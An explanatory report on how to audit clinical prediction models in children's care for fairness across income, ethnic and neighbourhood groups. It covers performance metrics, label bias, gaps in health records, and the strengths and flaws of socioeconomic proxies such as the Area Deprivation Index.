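# Evaluating the fairness of clinical prediction models across socioeconomic groups in children's care

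## Risk models in children's care and what a fairness audit asks

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that turns a patient's data into an estimated probability of a disease or event. Diagnostic models estimate the chance that a child has a condition now, such as a urinary tract infection. Prognostic models estimate the chance of a later event, such as an asthma attack or a hospital admission. Some models are short equations with five yes-or-no inputs, and others are machine-learning algorithms that use hundreds of items from the electronic health record. Clinicians use the estimates to help decide which children to test, treat, admit or watch more closely.

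A fairness audit checks whether a risk model works as well for some groups of children as for others. The groups here differ in socioeconomic status (a family's income, education, work, housing and access to resources) and in ethnicity and neighbourhood, which are often related to it. Developers train models on records of past care, which was unequal, so a model can look accurate overall and still work poorly for the children who already get the worst care.

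### From a probability to a decision

A risk threshold is the estimated probability at or above which a model recommends action, and children who reach it are "flagged". UTICalc, for example, estimates the risk of a urinary infection in feverish children aged 2 to 23 months from a handful of facts, such as the child's age, how high the fever is and whether it has another likely source. About 7% of feverish children under two who come to emergency departments have a urinary infection. Children that young cannot give a urine sample on request, so the quick way to get one is a catheter, which is uncomfortable. UTICalc recommends a catheter sample at an estimated risk of 2% or more (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026, *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*). A second calculation, which adds the urine results, recommends antibiotics at 5% or more.

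Of 50 children with a risk of exactly 2%, 49 have no infection, so whoever chose that threshold judged a missed infection to be far worse than an unneeded catheter. With this low threshold, the first version caught about 95% of infections but also flagged about 65% of the children who had none.

A table with four cells is enough to work out such rates. Take an invented clinic with a model that estimates each child's risk of an asthma attack needing emergency care in the next year. The clinic plans to offer a specialist review to every child at 10% or above. Before it does so, it runs the model silently for a year, so that no flag changes anyone's care, on 1,000 children from higher-income families and 1,000 from lower-income families. These are the results for the higher-income group:

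| | Had an attack | No attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (risk 10% or more) | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of the group that has or develops the outcome, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of children with the outcome whom the model flags, 80 of 100, or 80%; the other 20 are false negatives. The false positive rate is the share of children without the outcome whom the model flags, 180 of 900, or 20%. Many papers instead report specificity, which is 100% minus the false positive rate. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged children who have the outcome, 80 of 260, or 31%. It is easy to confuse with sensitivity because both fractions have the same 80 children as the numerator, but the denominator for sensitivity is all children who had an attack, while for positive predictive value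 it is all children the model flagged.

Positive predictive value depends heavily on prevalence. *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis* (Alpern, Scott and colleagues, 2025) presents models that use the first four hours of emergency department data to estimate a child's risk of sepsis, an infection that leads to organ failure, within 48 hours of arrival. The researchers tested the models on 719,298 visits, 0.37% of which led to sepsis, according to PECARN, the US research network whose hospitals supplied the records. With the threshold set to catch 90% of cases, the better model had a false positive rate of 19.3%. At these rates, it would correctly flag roughly 2,400 visits, miss 270 and flag 138,000 that did not lead to sepsis. Its positive predictive value would be 1.7%, or about one correct flag in every 59. The invented asthma model has a lower sensitivity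 and a slightly higher false positive rate, yet 31% of its flags are right, because asthma attacks are far more common in that clinic than sepsis is in an emergency department.

Two other measures need no threshold. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the children given a 30% risk will have the outcome. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model scores a random child with the outcome above a random child without it, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. The better sepsis model reached 0.94.

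A model can do well on one of these and badly on the other. If a programmer halved every estimate, the AUROC would stay the same because the children's order would not change, but fewer children would reach the threshold. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) therefore recommends that developers report AUROC together with a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility, and a plot of the estimates for patients with and without the outcome.

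### What an auditor wants to know

Developers usually report these measures as averages over all patients, which can hide poor performance in one group. In the invented clinic, 200 of the 1,000 lower-income children had an attack. The model flagged 140 of them and missed 60. It also flagged 120 of the 800 who had no attack. The model therefore flagged 260 children in each group, and a manager who compared only the number of reviews offered would see no difference. But sensitivity was 70% in the lower-income group and 80% in the other, and the model missed three times as many children with attacks in the lower-income group. The pooled sensitivity of 73% does not reveal either difference. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025) call this problem hidden stratification in *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*.

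An auditor therefore asks whether the model performs equally well in each group. A difference alone does not prove unfairness. Matos and colleagues expect performance to vary somewhat between groups in any model, so the audit should examine how large the difference is, where it comes from and whom it harms. The comparison also assumes that the records correctly show which children had an attack, an assumption that is least reliable for families who struggle to reach care.

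The auditor also has to ask whether the model's decisions help each group, because equal error rates do not guarantee that they do. Even when a flag is accurate, a specialist review helps a child less if the parent cannot take the morning off to attend it. Anderson and colleagues examined both error rates and benefit in UTICalc, comparing the first version, which used race (Black or not) as an input, with a 2022 version that dropped it. The revision brought the sensitivities for Black and other children closer together. They then traced the consequences of each recommendation, gave each outcome a value derived from its cost, and found no statistically significant change in the gap in value between the groups. This is weak evidence about the true size of the gap in benefit, because the values rest on a simplified picture of treatment and a non-significant result does not show that nothing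 changed. It is still a good reason to measure benefit directly instead of inferring it from error rates.

Matos and colleagues searched ten years of literature and found 62 fairness metrics, 18 of them designed for healthcare. Only one measured clinical utility. *Fairness gaps persist in clinical AI metrics* reports that the version of the review published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026 counted 63 metrics, still with only one measure of utility.

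### What is particular to children

Children have no income, job or degree, so auditors have to judge their socioeconomic status by their parents or their address. *Predicting the onset of internalizing disorders in early adolescence using deep learning*, on a model for conditions such as anxiety and depression, uses a direct measure, comparing performance across four bands of annual family income, from below $16,000 to above $75,000. Even a direct measure is hard to apply when a child lives in two households, and it can be out of date if a parent lost a job after the hospital recorded the family's details.

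The family also supplies much of the clinical information. Doctors treating children with inflammatory bowel disease use scores that depend partly on reported symptoms. In *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025) write that families with low health literacy, which is associated with low socioeconomic status, tend to under-report symptoms, so their children get lower scores and may wait longer for diagnosis or treatment. They describe this as a risk clinicians should look out for, but do not estimate its size. If they are right, a model can disadvantage poorer children even if it uses no socioeconomic variables.

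Normal values change with age. A heart rate ordinary in a baby would be alarming in a teenager, so the sepsis models use age-adjusted vital signs. In *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025) tested algorithms without such an adjustment. Children's hearts are larger relative to the chest than adults' hearts are. The team trained the algorithms on four sets of mostly adult chest X-rays to recognise an enlarged heart, set the thresholds on adult images, and then applied the algorithms to healthy children aged 10 or under from a hospital in Vietnam. Since all the children were healthy, every flag was a false positive. The false-positive rate rose steadily as age fell, whichever dataset the algorithm had learned from, and correcting for differences in image contrast did not remove the pattern. The test included no children with enlarged hearts, so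 it cannot show how many such cases the algorithms would miss.

Age matters to a socioeconomic audit too. If the lower-income children in a hospital's records are younger on average, a model that fails in infants will appear to fail in lower-income children. An auditor who does not compare children of similar ages may look for the wrong cause.

Serious outcomes are rare in children, which makes them hard to study. *External Validation of the Phoenix Sepsis Score in Children* covers 6,232 children with suspected sepsis, and even in this very sick population only 60 (1.0%) died in hospital. If a fifth of the children came from the poorest neighbourhoods and died at the same rate as the rest, an auditor would have 12 deaths to work with, and one more missed child would change the score's sensitivity in that group by about eight percentage points. Small numbers can also prevent an audit from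 testing the groups about which least is known. *Comparison of Machine Learning Algorithms Identifying Children at Increased Risk*, which concerns the risk that a child will be placed outside the home, limits its test for bias to Black and White children because so few placements occurred in any other group.

Finally, the datasets that developers share include few children. Hua and colleagues reviewed 203 public medical imaging datasets in *Nature Health* in April 2026. A third of the datasets gave no patient ages. In the 135 with usable ages, 6,026 of 512,608 patients (about 1.2%) were children, and only five datasets were exclusively paediatric, according to AuntMinnie's *Children ‘almost invisible’ in public imaging datasets*. In *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (2026), Cincinnati Children's, the hospital that led the work, compares this figure with the 22% of the US population who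 are children. That comparison overstates the shortfall because children have fewer scans than adults. A fairer benchmark is the share of US imaging examinations that involve children, which is roughly 4%, and the datasets' share is less than a third of that.

The shortage of children's data varies widely by data type. For every image of a child, public collections hold about 6 adult images in ultrasound, 128 in X-ray, 298 in MRI and 317 in CT. Hospitals routinely record emergency visits, so Alpern and colleagues could use data on 2.3 million visits by children. But a research network holds those records, and developers who rely on public images have nothing comparable. Public image collections include so few children that dividing them further by family income is mostly impractical.

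### How seldom anyone checks

Reviewers in several fields have found that few published models come with any test of fairness. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2025) covers 23 highly cited papers on cardiovascular disease and 22 on COVID-19. None of the 45 used a fairness metric. The reviewers had expected the COVID-19 papers to do better because such metrics were already well known when those papers were written. The finding covers only formal metrics in prominent papers on two diseases, mostly in adults. Comparing AUROC between the sexes or between racial groups was "somewhat common" in the same papers, but they rarely discussed what the differences meant for fairness.

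In children's medicine, the clearest count of how often AI studies report race or ethnicity comes from urology. Chae, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting of race and ethnicity in studies of artificial intelligence*, reviewed 81 studies of AI in paediatric urology. Only six (7.4%) reported the children's race or ethnicity. None of the six published a comparison of the model's performance between ethnic groups, even though four used race as an input to estimate a child's risk. None of the six reported any socioeconomic variable or where the families lived.

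The share is somewhat higher in reviews of mainly adult medicine, though they count different things. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* found that 8 of 121 studies (6.6%) either reported performance by subgroup or tried to reduce bias. In kidney transplantation, *Machine Learning for Predicting Delayed Graft Function and Graft Survival* found that 23 of 156 reports gave performance by subgroup of any kind, and fewer than half of the 156 assessed calibration even for patients as a whole. According to Asia Research News' *Check for copycat bias in medical AI*, Shannon Walston and colleagues at Osaka Metropolitan University collected 545 validation studies of commercial radiology products, of which 77 (about one in seven) gave both demographic details and subgroup results. The subgroups were sex, age and ethnicity, and the team did not set out to count socioeconomic status.

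The paediatric sepsis study is one of the exceptions. Alpern and colleagues compared their models across demographic groups and found similar performance except by insurance. AUROC was higher for children on Medicaid, the US public programme for people with low incomes, than for children with commercial insurance, which is the opposite of what most people would fear. But AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients. A model that ranks Medicaid patients better may still miss more of them at a given threshold if its risk estimates for them are too low.

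## Checking the decision, the predicted outcome and the records

### What a flag leads to

An auditor starts by writing down what happens to a child after a flag, because that determines which errors do the most harm. In the invented asthma clinic, a flag brings a specialist review. Missing a child who needs help before an attack is worse than taking up a family's morning with an unnecessary review, so the auditor looks first at sensitivity, which was 70% in the lower-income group and 80% in the higher-income group. If a flag instead sent an inspector to the home to look for neglected treatment, the false positive rate would matter most. The same table shows that lower-income families do better on that measure, with a rate of 15% (120 of 800) against 20% in the higher-income group.

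Some flags can do harm both ways. With UTICalc, unneeded catheters and missed infections both matter, so an audit has to compare both rates.

Where help is scarce, the main concern is failing to identify children who need it. In *Low-cost and scalable machine learning model for identifying children and adolescents*, Lavado, Costa and colleagues (2025) worked with a Portuguese oral health organisation that wanted to know which schoolchildren to encourage to see a dentist. They had questionnaires and dentists' examinations for 2,133 students aged 5 to 19 in Seixal, near Lisbon. The first model defined poor oral health as three or more decayed, missing or filled teeth, which 744 students (35%) had. The second used a cut-off of four. Both used age, social assistance and answers about habits such as toothbrushing and sugary breakfasts. They ranked students only modestly well, with AUROCs of 0.64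 and 0.65.

The team audited the models assuming a programme had room for 10% of the students, or 213. Even a perfect model could reach only 29% of the 744 with poor oral health. The first model selected these students 1.4 times as often as random selection would, so roughly 104 of them would get a place and the other 640 would not. To check whether the misses were spread evenly, the team compared sensitivity between groups and counted any ratio from 0.80 to 1.25 as fair. The models fell well outside that range. Among students with poor oral health, they were two to five times as likely to select those on social assistance as those without it. They were also more likely to select girls than boys, and the youngest and oldest students than those in between.

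It is debatable whether a programme for poorer children should correct such a gap. Students on social assistance had more affected teeth on average (2.6 against 2.0), and a family that already pays for a dentist loses little if the model does not flag its child, but a family just above the income limit for assistance may lose a lot. Correcting the gap also made the first model less precise. When Lavado and colleagues equalised sensitivity, its positive predictive value at the 10% cut-off fell by 15 percentage points, which would take it from about 49% to 34%, no better than choosing students at random.

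False flags matter more when the prediction concerns the family itself. *Comparison of Machine Learning Algorithms Identifying Children at Increased Risk* describes models from Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio that estimate a child's chance of being placed outside the home within a year. The researchers used Medicaid claims for 31,518 children in two non-urban counties, 327 of whom (1.0%) were placed at least once. They focused on thresholds with a specificity of 90% or more (a false positive rate of 10% or less), because more false flags would waste money meant for prevention. With one prediction per child, a model with a 10% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 3,100 children. Even if it also flagged all 327 children who were placed, about nine in ten flags would be wrong.

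The hospital intends to offer flagged families care coordination, in which staff help them find services. A wrongly flagged family could decline this help or benefit from it. If a child protection agency used the same scores to decide whom to investigate, the 3,100 false flags would become the main harm.

To compare Black and White children, the researchers used a partial AUROC, which measures ranking only over the thresholds with at least 90% specificity. They rescaled it so that 0.5 again meant chance. They tested a logistic regression and a more complex model built from decision trees, each with and without race as an input:

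| Model | Black children | White children | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression without race | 0.536 | 0.567 | 0.02 |
| Regression with race | 0.545 | 0.568 | 0.11 |
| Decision trees without race | 0.575 | 0.574 | 0.95 |
| Decision trees with race | 0.580 | 0.583 | 0.81 |

Only the simplest model had a statistically significant gap, but just 43 Black children were placed, so the test could easily have missed a real gap. Across all thresholds, all four models tended to rank White children more accurately.

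Partial AUROC suits a programme that offers help, but it would not be enough for one that investigates families. It sets the 90% specificity separately within each group, whereas an agency would normally apply one threshold to everyone. The decision-tree model with race generally gave Black children higher risk estimates, so a common threshold could wrongly flag more Black families even though the partial AUROCs are nearly equal. The researchers advise testing specific thresholds before anyone uses the model.

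### How label bias arises

The two studies also differ in how the outcome was recorded. Dentists examined the Portuguese students whether or not they had ever sought treatment. The measure is imperfect because a filled tooth counts as much as a decayed one, and a child with three fillings may need no treatment now. But it depends much less on other people's decisions than a foster care placement does. In 2022, Black children made up 14% of US children and 21% of those entering foster care. A model trained on placements learns to predict agencies' decisions, including any unequal treatment in them, and an audit that treats placements as the true outcome cannot detect that unequal treatment.

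Label bias is error that arises when the outcome a model learns to predict, called the label, measures true need less well in one group than in another. It usually starts when a health system wants to find the patients who most need help but has no record of need itself, so developers use a stand-in such as a diagnosis or the cost of care. The stand-in depends on both how ill patients are and how easily they get care. If one group gets less care for the same illness, its recorded values are lower, and the model learns to give its members lower scores. An auditor who checks the scores against the same stand-in won't detect the bias, because the predictions match the records.

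The best-known case concerns adults. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for care management, which gives people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, health systems applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored at or above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th. The study used scores and health records from 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, all insured. The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the next year.

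Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, although the algorithm looked fair when judged by cost. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure. Yet the two groups went on to have similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995, and in the top 5% of scores they cost $35,541 and $34,059. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost understated how ill they were.

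Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a selection without this gap. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation may understate the bias, because the count of chronic conditions relies on diagnoses, and people who get less care have fewer chances to be diagnosed.

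The study compared racial groups, but part of the proposed explanation is poverty. Even insured patients may lack transport or be unable to leave work or children to see a doctor. Children face the same obstacles when a parent has to take them.

To see how much the choice of outcome mattered, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, again without race. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. Changing the outcome made the model only a little less accurate at identifying patients with high spending. The top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all spending under the chronic-conditions model, compared with 16.5% under the model built to predict spending. Doctors' judgement had corrected much less of the bias. Of the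 patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. An experimental version that predicted a mixture of health and cost cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758. Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* reports that New York's financial and health departments wrote to the insurer's chief executive on 25 October 2019. In the letter, quoted in FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, the departments named the product as Impact Pro and told the company either to show that it did not discriminate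 or to stop using it.

### Outcomes in children's records

A paediatric model can have the same fault even if it predicts something more clinical than cost. Hospital admission is a common choice because every hospital records it. But if a family lives far away or has no car, a doctor may admit a child with breathing trouble who could otherwise go home. Admission then overstates how ill poorer children are. It understates their illness if parents come late, leave before a bed is free or go to a hospital whose records the developers do not have. An auditor cannot tell which effect is larger without checking how ill the admitted children in each group were.

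A diagnosis code is recorded only if the patient has a visit, a clinician recognises the condition and someone enters the code. Researchers must also decide which codes count. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of electronic health records (EHR) data continuity*, applied three definitions of type 2 diabetes to patients in Florida, mostly older adults. The first required two outpatient diagnoses within 18 months or one hospital stay with the diagnosis. The second required one diagnosis followed within 90 days by a diabetes prescription, and the third required one followed within 90 days by a high blood sugar result. Of the 34,130 patients who met at least one definition, only 802 met all three. Hispanic patients made up 16.3% of the cases defined by prescriptions and 11.6% of those defined by laboratory results. In a children's clinic, a rule that requires a prescription or a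 second visit would leave out some children whose families could not manage either.

In the invented asthma clinic, suppose that 40 more lower-income children had an attack that needed emergency care, but their families went elsewhere or coped at home. The clinic's table includes all 40 among the 800 children recorded as having no attack. If the model flagged 10 of them, those 10 appear as false positives, and the 30 it missed appear as true negatives. The sensitivity calculated from the table is 70%, but the true figure is 150 of 240, or 62.5%, and no further analysis of the same table could reveal the error.

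Clinicians' choices about what to measure can affect whether a child meets sepsis criteria, even though these criteria seem more objective because they use measurements. The Phoenix score gives points for signs of organ failure, including abnormal laboratory results and treatments such as drugs to support blood pressure. A child cannot get points for an abnormal result if nobody ordered the test.

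Care for sepsis also varies by neighbourhood. Rutman, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Association between Child Opportunity Index and paediatric sepsis recognition and treatment*, studied 31,260 cases from 2017 to 2021 at 24 US hospitals in a programme to improve sepsis care. They divided the children into five groups by the Child Opportunity Index, which measures neighbourhood conditions that matter for children's development. Staff most often recognised sepsis through a standard protocol, such as a screening tool or a set of ready-made orders, in children from the highest-opportunity neighbourhoods (67.7%). These children were also the most likely to receive all the recommended care (46%), meaning recognition by protocol, fluids within an hour and antibiotics within three hours. Recognition improved in every group over the period, and most among inpatients from the lowest-opportunity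 neighbourhoods.

These differences affect both the outcome a model predicts and its inputs. If the developer defines sepsis by the use of the standard orders, the model will underestimate how common sepsis is in poor neighbourhoods. Even with a better definition, the model will have less information about children without a completed screening form. The study covers only cases that the hospitals counted as sepsis, so it cannot show whether they missed more cases in some neighbourhoods than in others. Because of the improvement over time, a model trained on records from 2017 may also reflect larger gaps in care than the hospitals have now.

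### Children with thinner records

Even if the predicted outcome is sound, a model may have less information about some children than others. A child who sees a doctor twice a year is more likely to have a diagnosis, a weight or a parent's illness recorded than one who comes only in emergencies. Most models assume that a child without a recorded diagnosis doesn't have the condition, so missing asthma records in poorer families, for example, can make a child at high risk look healthy.

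Some models use healthcare visits almost directly as a sign of risk. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* cites a stroke model whose significant predictors included colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. These predictors mainly show that a patient uses a lot of healthcare, so the model may work less well for people who rarely see a doctor.

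Poorer patients' records are not always less complete. Huang and colleagues compared health records with insurance claims to estimate how much of each patient's care the records included. By the first definition of diabetes, 39% of Hispanic patients and 35% of Black patients had relatively complete records, compared with 20% of White patients. The researchers suggest this may be because their data included Medicaid claims. A model trained on the more complete records performed much worse on the less complete ones, with an AUROC of 0.57, compared with 0.90 on records similar to those it was trained on.

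Missing basic details can also be related to the outcome. In the Ohio placement study, 15 of the 5,644 children whose race was recorded as other or unknown had a placement (0.3%), compared with 1.2% of White children and 1.6% of Black children. One possible reason is that agencies fill in missing details once they become involved with a family. If so, dropping children of unknown race would remove mostly children without a placement and raise the apparent placement rate among the rest.

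Follow-up is the third weak point. If a family moves or loses its insurance, a later asthma attack may never reach the clinic's records, and the child appears to have stayed well. A similar problem arises when the predicted outcome is entry into foster care. A child's Medicaid number often changes on entry, so a search by that number alone would lose children just when the outcome occurred. The Ohio researchers avoided most of these losses by using a separate identifier that stays with each child.

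A model does not always perform worse for disadvantaged children. Campbell, Bose and Masino (2024), in *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data*, tested a model that recognises new obesity from children's diagnoses. They started with 49,694 pairs of children from Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, matching each child who had become obese between 2009 and 2017 with a similar child of healthy weight. They kept only the 4,777 pairs, fewer than one in ten, in which both children had a body mass index recorded at two relevant visits and usable insurance details. A filter this strict tends to favour families who attend regularly.

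The inputs were 70 patterns of diagnoses, together with age, sex, race and Medicaid enrolment, which the researchers used as a sign of low income. They trained four types of algorithm and averaged each one's AUROC over 200 random splits of the data. The ranges below cover all four algorithms:

| Group | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All children | 0.76–0.78 |
| On Medicaid or the related children's programme | 0.79–0.80 |
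| Not on either | 0.74–0.76 |
| Black | 0.78–0.79 |
| White | 0.74–0.76 |
| Hispanic | 0.74–0.77 |
| Asian | 0.74–0.77 |
| Multiple races | 0.73–0.76 |
| Race unknown | 0.72–0.73 |
| Aged 2–4 | 0.75–0.76 |
| Aged 5–11 | 0.79–0.80 |
| Aged 12–18 | 0.75–0.76 |

All four algorithms ranked children more accurately among Medicaid patients and among Black children than among the rest, and they did worst for children whose race was unknown. Campbell and colleagues looked for the reason by shuffling one input at a time and measuring how far the AUROC fell. An earlier asthma diagnosis was the most useful input for three of the four algorithms. Black children made up 25% of the study but 49% of those with that diagnosis, and for Medicaid patients the figures were 32% and 47%. The researchers think the algorithms did better in these groups because more of the children had the most informative diagnoses.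 That is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by retraining the algorithms without the asthma diagnosis.

They also describe where bias can enter. The raw data can be biased by unequal access and treatment (which they call "pernicious" bias), measurement errors, and differences between the patients in the records and the wider community. Developers can add more bias when they design the model and choose an algorithm. Clinicians may then interpret or use the results unequally, and their decisions can widen existing disparities.

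The researchers expect the model to perform similarly in practice, but their design makes that doubtful. All the comparison children had a healthy weight, so the study left out children who were overweight but not obese. Those children are probably the hardest to classify. Because the researchers chose a sample in which half the children were obese, the results don't show how well calibrated the model would be in an ordinary clinic.

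### Checks to run first

An auditor can do the following before computing any performance metric:

1. Ask clinicians and parents what will happen to flagged and missed children, how many places the service has and which error would do more harm. Choose the main metric at this point, so that nobody can pick the most flattering one later.
2. Describe the ideal outcome before looking at the available fields. Center for Applied AI at Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) makes defining the problem the first step in measuring bias. For the asthma clinic, the ideal might be an attack that a specialist review could have prevented, which is narrower than any emergency visit for asthma.
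3. Compare the recorded outcome with a second measure of need. Among children with similar risk estimates, the clinic could check whether lower-income children have worse lung function. If several outcomes are available, *AEquity*, a tool described in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, can help to choose between them. Its developers tried it on total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions, using the records of only 1,024 patients.
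4. Take a random sample of children without the recorded outcome from each group, and look for missed cases in clinical notes, other hospitals' records or calls to families. Use the same effort in every group, or the search will create a new difference.
5. For each group, count the visits per child before the prediction, the share of children missing each important input and the share whose records continue to the end of follow-up. Keep children with unknown income or ethnicity as a separate group.
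6. Compare the children whom the study's entry rules exclude with those who remain, and repeat the comparison for each year of data. If a hospital changed its screening or coding during the period, check whether the change reached every group at the same time.

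## Placing children in income, ethnic and neighbourhood groups

An auditor comparing a model's results between richer and poorer children first has to know which children are poor. Hospital records seldom include family income, so most audits use a stand-in such as insurance type or neighbourhood. Researchers have not settled on one. Bhaktaram, Kress and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Neighborhood Socioeconomic Status in Children’s Health Research*, counted 121 neighbourhood measures in US research published from 2013 to 2022. Every stand-in puts some children in the wrong group, which changes the gap the audit finds.

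### Measures of the family

Reported income is the most direct measure, but people in UK surveys skip questions about income more often than any others. For that reason, *The Burden of Caring for Children with Emotional or Conduct Disorders* uses housing tenure instead, grouping families by whether they own their home, rent privately, or rent from a council or housing association. Income figures are also hard to interpret without family size, because the same income has to support more people in a larger family.

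Parental education is easier to ask about than income and seldom changes after a child is born, but that stability means it can't show that a parent has just lost a job. It is also a poor substitute for income. *The impact of socio-economic status on health related quality of life* reported a correlation of 0.55 between the two among families of children with heart disease, so each accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the other.

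US hospitals know how each child is insured because they need this information for billing, and auditors often treat Medicaid coverage as a sign of poverty. However, this yes-or-no measure puts a family just under the income limit in the same group as one with almost no income. In a country where everyone has the same public cover, insurance status gives no information about family income.

The HOUSES index estimates a household's socioeconomic status from the home's value, floor area, number of bedrooms and number of bathrooms, which US counties record for tax purposes. Mayo Clinic's *Methodology* explains that the programme converts each figure to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the county average, and adds the four scores. A home that is 1.0 standard deviations below average in value, 0.8 in floor area, 0.5 in bedrooms and 0.7 in bathrooms has a total of −3.0.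 Researchers usually divide the totals into quarters and treat the lowest quarter as low status, as one audit of asthma models did.

Because the scores are relative to the county, a family in the bottom quarter of a rich county might be in the middle of a poor one. Mayo Clinic defends this in its *FAQ*, arguing that housing explains most of the regional difference in living costs. The programme can usually match 95% or more of patients, including those in rented flats, but not those who give a P.O. box or a non-residential address. The unmatched patients may include families with no stable home, whom an auditor would most want to keep in the data.

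HOUSES describes the home and not the family's finances, so two families who share a large house to save on rent would look well off. The developers considered adding home ownership but left it out because it made no significant difference to their results, according to *Socioeconomic Disparities in Preemptive Kidney Transplant Rates in Children*.

### Measures of the neighbourhood

The Area Deprivation Index (ADI) ranks US census block groups, areas of 600 to 3,000 people, from 1 (least deprived) to 100. It combines 17 census indicators of income, education, employment and housing. The University of Wisconsin centre that publishes it advises against linking the scores to five-digit ZIP codes or to census tracts, which are larger than block groups (Center for Health Disparities Research's *About the Neighborhood Atlas® and Area Deprivation Index (ADI)*). An auditor therefore needs each child's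 full address to assign an ADI score.

The published index has a serious arithmetical fault. Its publishers multiply each indicator by its weight without first putting the indicators on a common scale, although most are proportions between 0 and 1 and four are in dollars. In *Deciphering the Neighborhood Atlas Area Deprivation Index*, Petterson (2023) calculated the score for an area fairly deprived on every indicator. Its median home value of $96,800, multiplied by a weight of −0.0688, moved the score by about 6,660 points, while its poverty rate of 21%, multiplied by 0.0977, moved it by 0.02. Home value and income together made up 98.8% of the total. Scores Petterson calculated this way had a correlation above 0.9999 with the published 2020 ranking.

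The fault matters most where homes are expensive. Nearly all of Washington, DC falls in the three least deprived tenths of the national ranking, so a children's hospital there would have hardly any patients classed as deprived to compare with the rest. The nearly 1,000 peer-reviewed articles that the index's publishers cite in its defence do not answer the criticism, because home values are related to health and would produce many published associations on their own.

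Gladish, Phillips and Rehkopf (2026), in *Estimation of Mortality via the Neighborhood Atlas and Reproducible Area Deprivation Indices*, offer a corrected version of the Neighborhood Atlas index called ReADI, with open code. The two versions differ by 20 or more percentile points in 26.2% of block groups, and the original tends to understate deprivation in cities. Where they disagreed that much, the corrected index explained about six percentage points more of the variation in life expectancy between tracts. This advantage may be overstated, because the life expectancy figures are estimated partly from local income data, which favours an index that tracks poverty closely.

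The Child Opportunity Index covers more than money. Version 3.0 has 44 indicators in three domains (education, health and environment, and social and economic), including school quality, pollution and access to green space. Noelke, McArdle and colleagues (2024), in *Child Opportunity Index 3.0 Technical Documentation*, describe how they built it:

1. They converted each indicator to a z-score, reversing those for which a high value is bad.
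2. They gave more weight to indicators that correlate more strongly with four outcomes: income at age 35, the chance of living in a low-poverty area at 35, and adults' mental and physical health.
3. They limited the differences between weights so that no single indicator could dominate, and combined the indicators into 14 subdomains and then an overall score.
4. They ranked census tracts from 1 to 100 and sorted them into five levels, from very low to very high opportunity.

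All four outcomes used to set the weights concern adults. The index therefore reflects how places relate to people's later lives and general health, and may be less informative about a child's immediate risk of sepsis. It leaves out the area's racial make-up, which helps an auditor who wants to examine ethnicity separately.

England, France, Canada and New Zealand have their own area deprivation indices. *Assessment of the ecological bias of seven aggregate social deprivation indices* tests seven French indices against the circumstances of 10,000 people who had health examinations in 2006. The indices separated deprived people from the rest fairly well, with AUROCs close to 0.7. They reflected income better than education or occupation, and were suitable for measuring deprivation but not affluence. A French auditor could use one to identify a poorer group, but would be less confident that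 a "wealthy" comparison group was wealthy.

An area index gives everyone in an area the same score. Moss, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparisons of individual- and area-level socioeconomic status as proxies for individual-level measures*, compared the household incomes of US adults with the median income of their census tract. When both were split at the national median, tract income misclassified 38% of people: 21% had low incomes but lived in richer tracts, and 17% had high incomes but lived in poorer ones. Area scores can also miss hardship that patients report themselves. *Area-level social determinants of health and individual-level social risks* found that, among 1.33 million patients, scores on the ADI and two similar indices barely differed between those who reported social risks and those who did not.

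### The Ohio birth records

*Racial Fairness of Individual- and Community-Level Proxies of Socioeconomic Status* (Makkad, Saini and colleagues, 2024) is the largest direct test of such proxies in children. It used Ohio birth records for 1,257,391 children born from 2012 to 2021 to check how well two common proxies identified children with low socioeconomic status, defined as having a birthing parent who had not finished high school. About 13% of births met this definition.

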